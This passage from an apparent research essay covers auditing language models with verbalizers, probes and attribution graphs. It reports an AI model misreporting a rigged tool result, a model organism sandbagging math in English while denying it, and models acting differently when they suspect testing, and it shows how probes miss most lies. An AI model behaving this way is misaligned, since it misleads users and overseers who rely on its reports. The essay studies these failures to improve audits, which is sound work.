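Tools that use unrelated methods can still make the same error if they detect the same misleading signal, such as how artificial a prompt looks. Their agreement would then confirm that the signal exists, but not what it means.

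An NLA's reconstructor is the clearest example of a check that isn't independent, because it trained together with the verbalizer. On Dingeto's template stories, the original reconstructor scored the explanations 0.17 to 0.38 higher (out of 1) than an independent one did, because it relied on the private code. A linear probe was a better check. On a version of Pythia-160M trained to keep certain words easy to read, an independent probe separated the verbalizer's true claims about those words from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without that training.

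Asking the same judge twice adds little. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the steps of AI agents as harmless or as part of a secret side task. When they repeated the request, Haiku gave the same label 95–97% of the time. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 label 40 disputed steps from one benchmark, using the full transcript. Opus agreed with Haiku's original label on nine of them. Asking Haiku again raised this to 12, while showing Haiku the agent's reasoning raised it to 22. On a second benchmark, however, repeating the request and adding the reasoning helped about equally. Opus and Haiku are also both Claude models, so Opus isn't a fully independent check.

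Repeated samples from a verbalizer also shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. If ten samples from one activation all mention a hidden goal, multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 2 gives 1,024, which raises a 5% prior to 98%. But if the samples would all repeat the same mistake, the ratio should be applied only once, which raises the prior to about 10%. In the Taboo experiments, none of the 20 samples was correct in 44–64% of cases. Explanations of neighboring tokens also overlap, because their activations depend on nearly the same text. A claim that recurs across tokens is more likely to be true, but the auditor should measure how much more likely and count the repeated mentions as a single report.

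### A tool result that the model ignored

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes disregarded surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

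This could be an innocent mistake or a small deception. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then looked back at that answer. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

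They tested the explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before the tool had returned anything. The model's final answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

This is good support for the claim that the model had computed 491 in advance. An attribution graph doesn't use the verbalizer, and a label such as "ends in 91" is easy to check against the numbers in the prompt. The graph would probably have looked different if the explanation had been wrong, for instance if the model had misread the tool's output. Gradients only approximate a feature's effect, so a stronger test would be to suppress the "91" features and see whether the model then reported 492.

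The graph provides little evidence about whether the model intended to deceive. The conclusion that it didn't rests on the absence of deception from the NLA's output before the final answer. That is weak evidence, because the NLA missed even written suspicion on the blackmail test. An auditor could reasonably report the mechanism as a finding and leave the question of intent open.

### Lies that neither tool flagged

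On the math-sandbagger organism, by contrast, the tools agree but may both be wrong. The organism answers math questions incorrectly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The axial probe flagged 13 of its 282 false denials, and the activation oracle flagged 18.

If neither tool flags a lie, an auditor who assumes both have average recall would treat this as fairly strong evidence that the model was honest, lowering a 5% prior probability of lying to about 1.6%. But both tools missed nearly all of this organism's lies. With their actual recall, the probability falls only to 4.7%, so their agreement is almost no evidence of honesty.

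Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it was lying. In its written reasoning, it tends to describe itself as "trained to underperform", whereas another organism writes that it knows the user is male. A model could accept a statement about its training without believing anything about what it does. To test this, they started the conversation with a math question and the organism's own wrong answer, then asked about the hidden goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the probe works when the model has reason to believe it has the goal.

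This result has another explanation. The probe was trained on lies that a careful reader could catch, and a wrong answer earlier in the conversation makes the denial that kind of lie. The final question, "Did you respond truthfully?", could also refer to the math answer, in which case "Yes" would be false for a different reason. The AUROC rose for all eight organisms, so some of the improvement probably comes from evidence in the text. The experiment shows that the probe can detect these denials in a more favorable setting, but not that the belief was absent in the original setting.

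Two other facts suggest that the activations held at least some relevant information. The oracle ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the probe, though it caught few lies at a strict threshold. The researchers also kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden goal, so the model had represented the goal in some form while writing its reply. They removed that reasoning before using the tools, which might also have removed the belief. But in a separate test that kept the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.70.

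The evidence doesn't show whether the belief is absent or was missed, but for many purposes the auditor doesn't need to know. An auditor who wants to know whether the model underperforms on math can test this directly by asking it the same questions in English and Spanish, whatever the model believes. The hard part is thinking of that comparison, and a vague lead from a verbalizer could be more useful for this than its error rate suggests.

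### Verbalizer evidence in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a workflow in which an NLA suggests a hypothesis and a more resource-intensive method tests it. They look for themes in the explanations, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and check what they can against the transcript. For the main case studies, they also looked for support from steering, attribution graphs, prompt changes, or the training data. They therefore treat a verbalizer's text as a reason to investigate further, which is roughly the weight its likelihood ratio would justify.

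Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their measure of test awareness only for comparisons. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, instead takes the figures to mean that Claude thinks it is being tested in about 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% of real conversations.

The two rates give a likelihood ratio of at least 26 in favor of a flagged transcript coming from the benchmark rather than from a real user. But the auditor already knows where each transcript came from, and needs to know whether the model believed it was being tested. A model could recognize a familiar type of task without believing this, and one explanation that counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format". Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%, but this only shows that the grader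 classifies the text as they do.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are similarly cautious about probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more optimistic about using probes to monitor deployed models, but they consider the lack of understanding of personas a bottleneck for ambitious audits before release.

### Steps for resolving a conflict

Suppose an NLA explanation includes the phrase "constructed scenario", but a probe for test awareness gives a low score. An auditor could proceed in this order:

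1. **Write down what each result claims.** The NLA's phrase may mean only that the prompt looks artificial, while the probe's score depends on whatever separated its training examples. Both results could be correct.
2. **Check that each tool could have detected the property here.** Add a sentence telling the model that it is being tested, and read the same layer and token positions again. If a tool's output doesn't change, its earlier failure to report awareness means little.
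3. **Look for a shortcut.** Give the transcript to a model without the activations and see whether it also describes a constructed scenario. Test the probe on ordinary requests laid out like exam questions.
4. **Measure both error rates on the closest known cases.** If there are none, try a range of plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes.
5. **Combine the results.** Count repeated samples, neighboring tokens and closely related models as one report unless there is evidence that their errors are independent.
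6. **Run an experiment for which the explanations predict different outcomes.** If the model suspects a test, making the scenario more realistic should change its behavior as well as the NLA's text. If it has only noticed an odd prompt, the text may change while the behavior stays the same.
7. **Report the remaining range if the conflict persists.** A 10% chance that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test is too low to present as a finding, but it may be high enough to delay a release while the auditor investigates.
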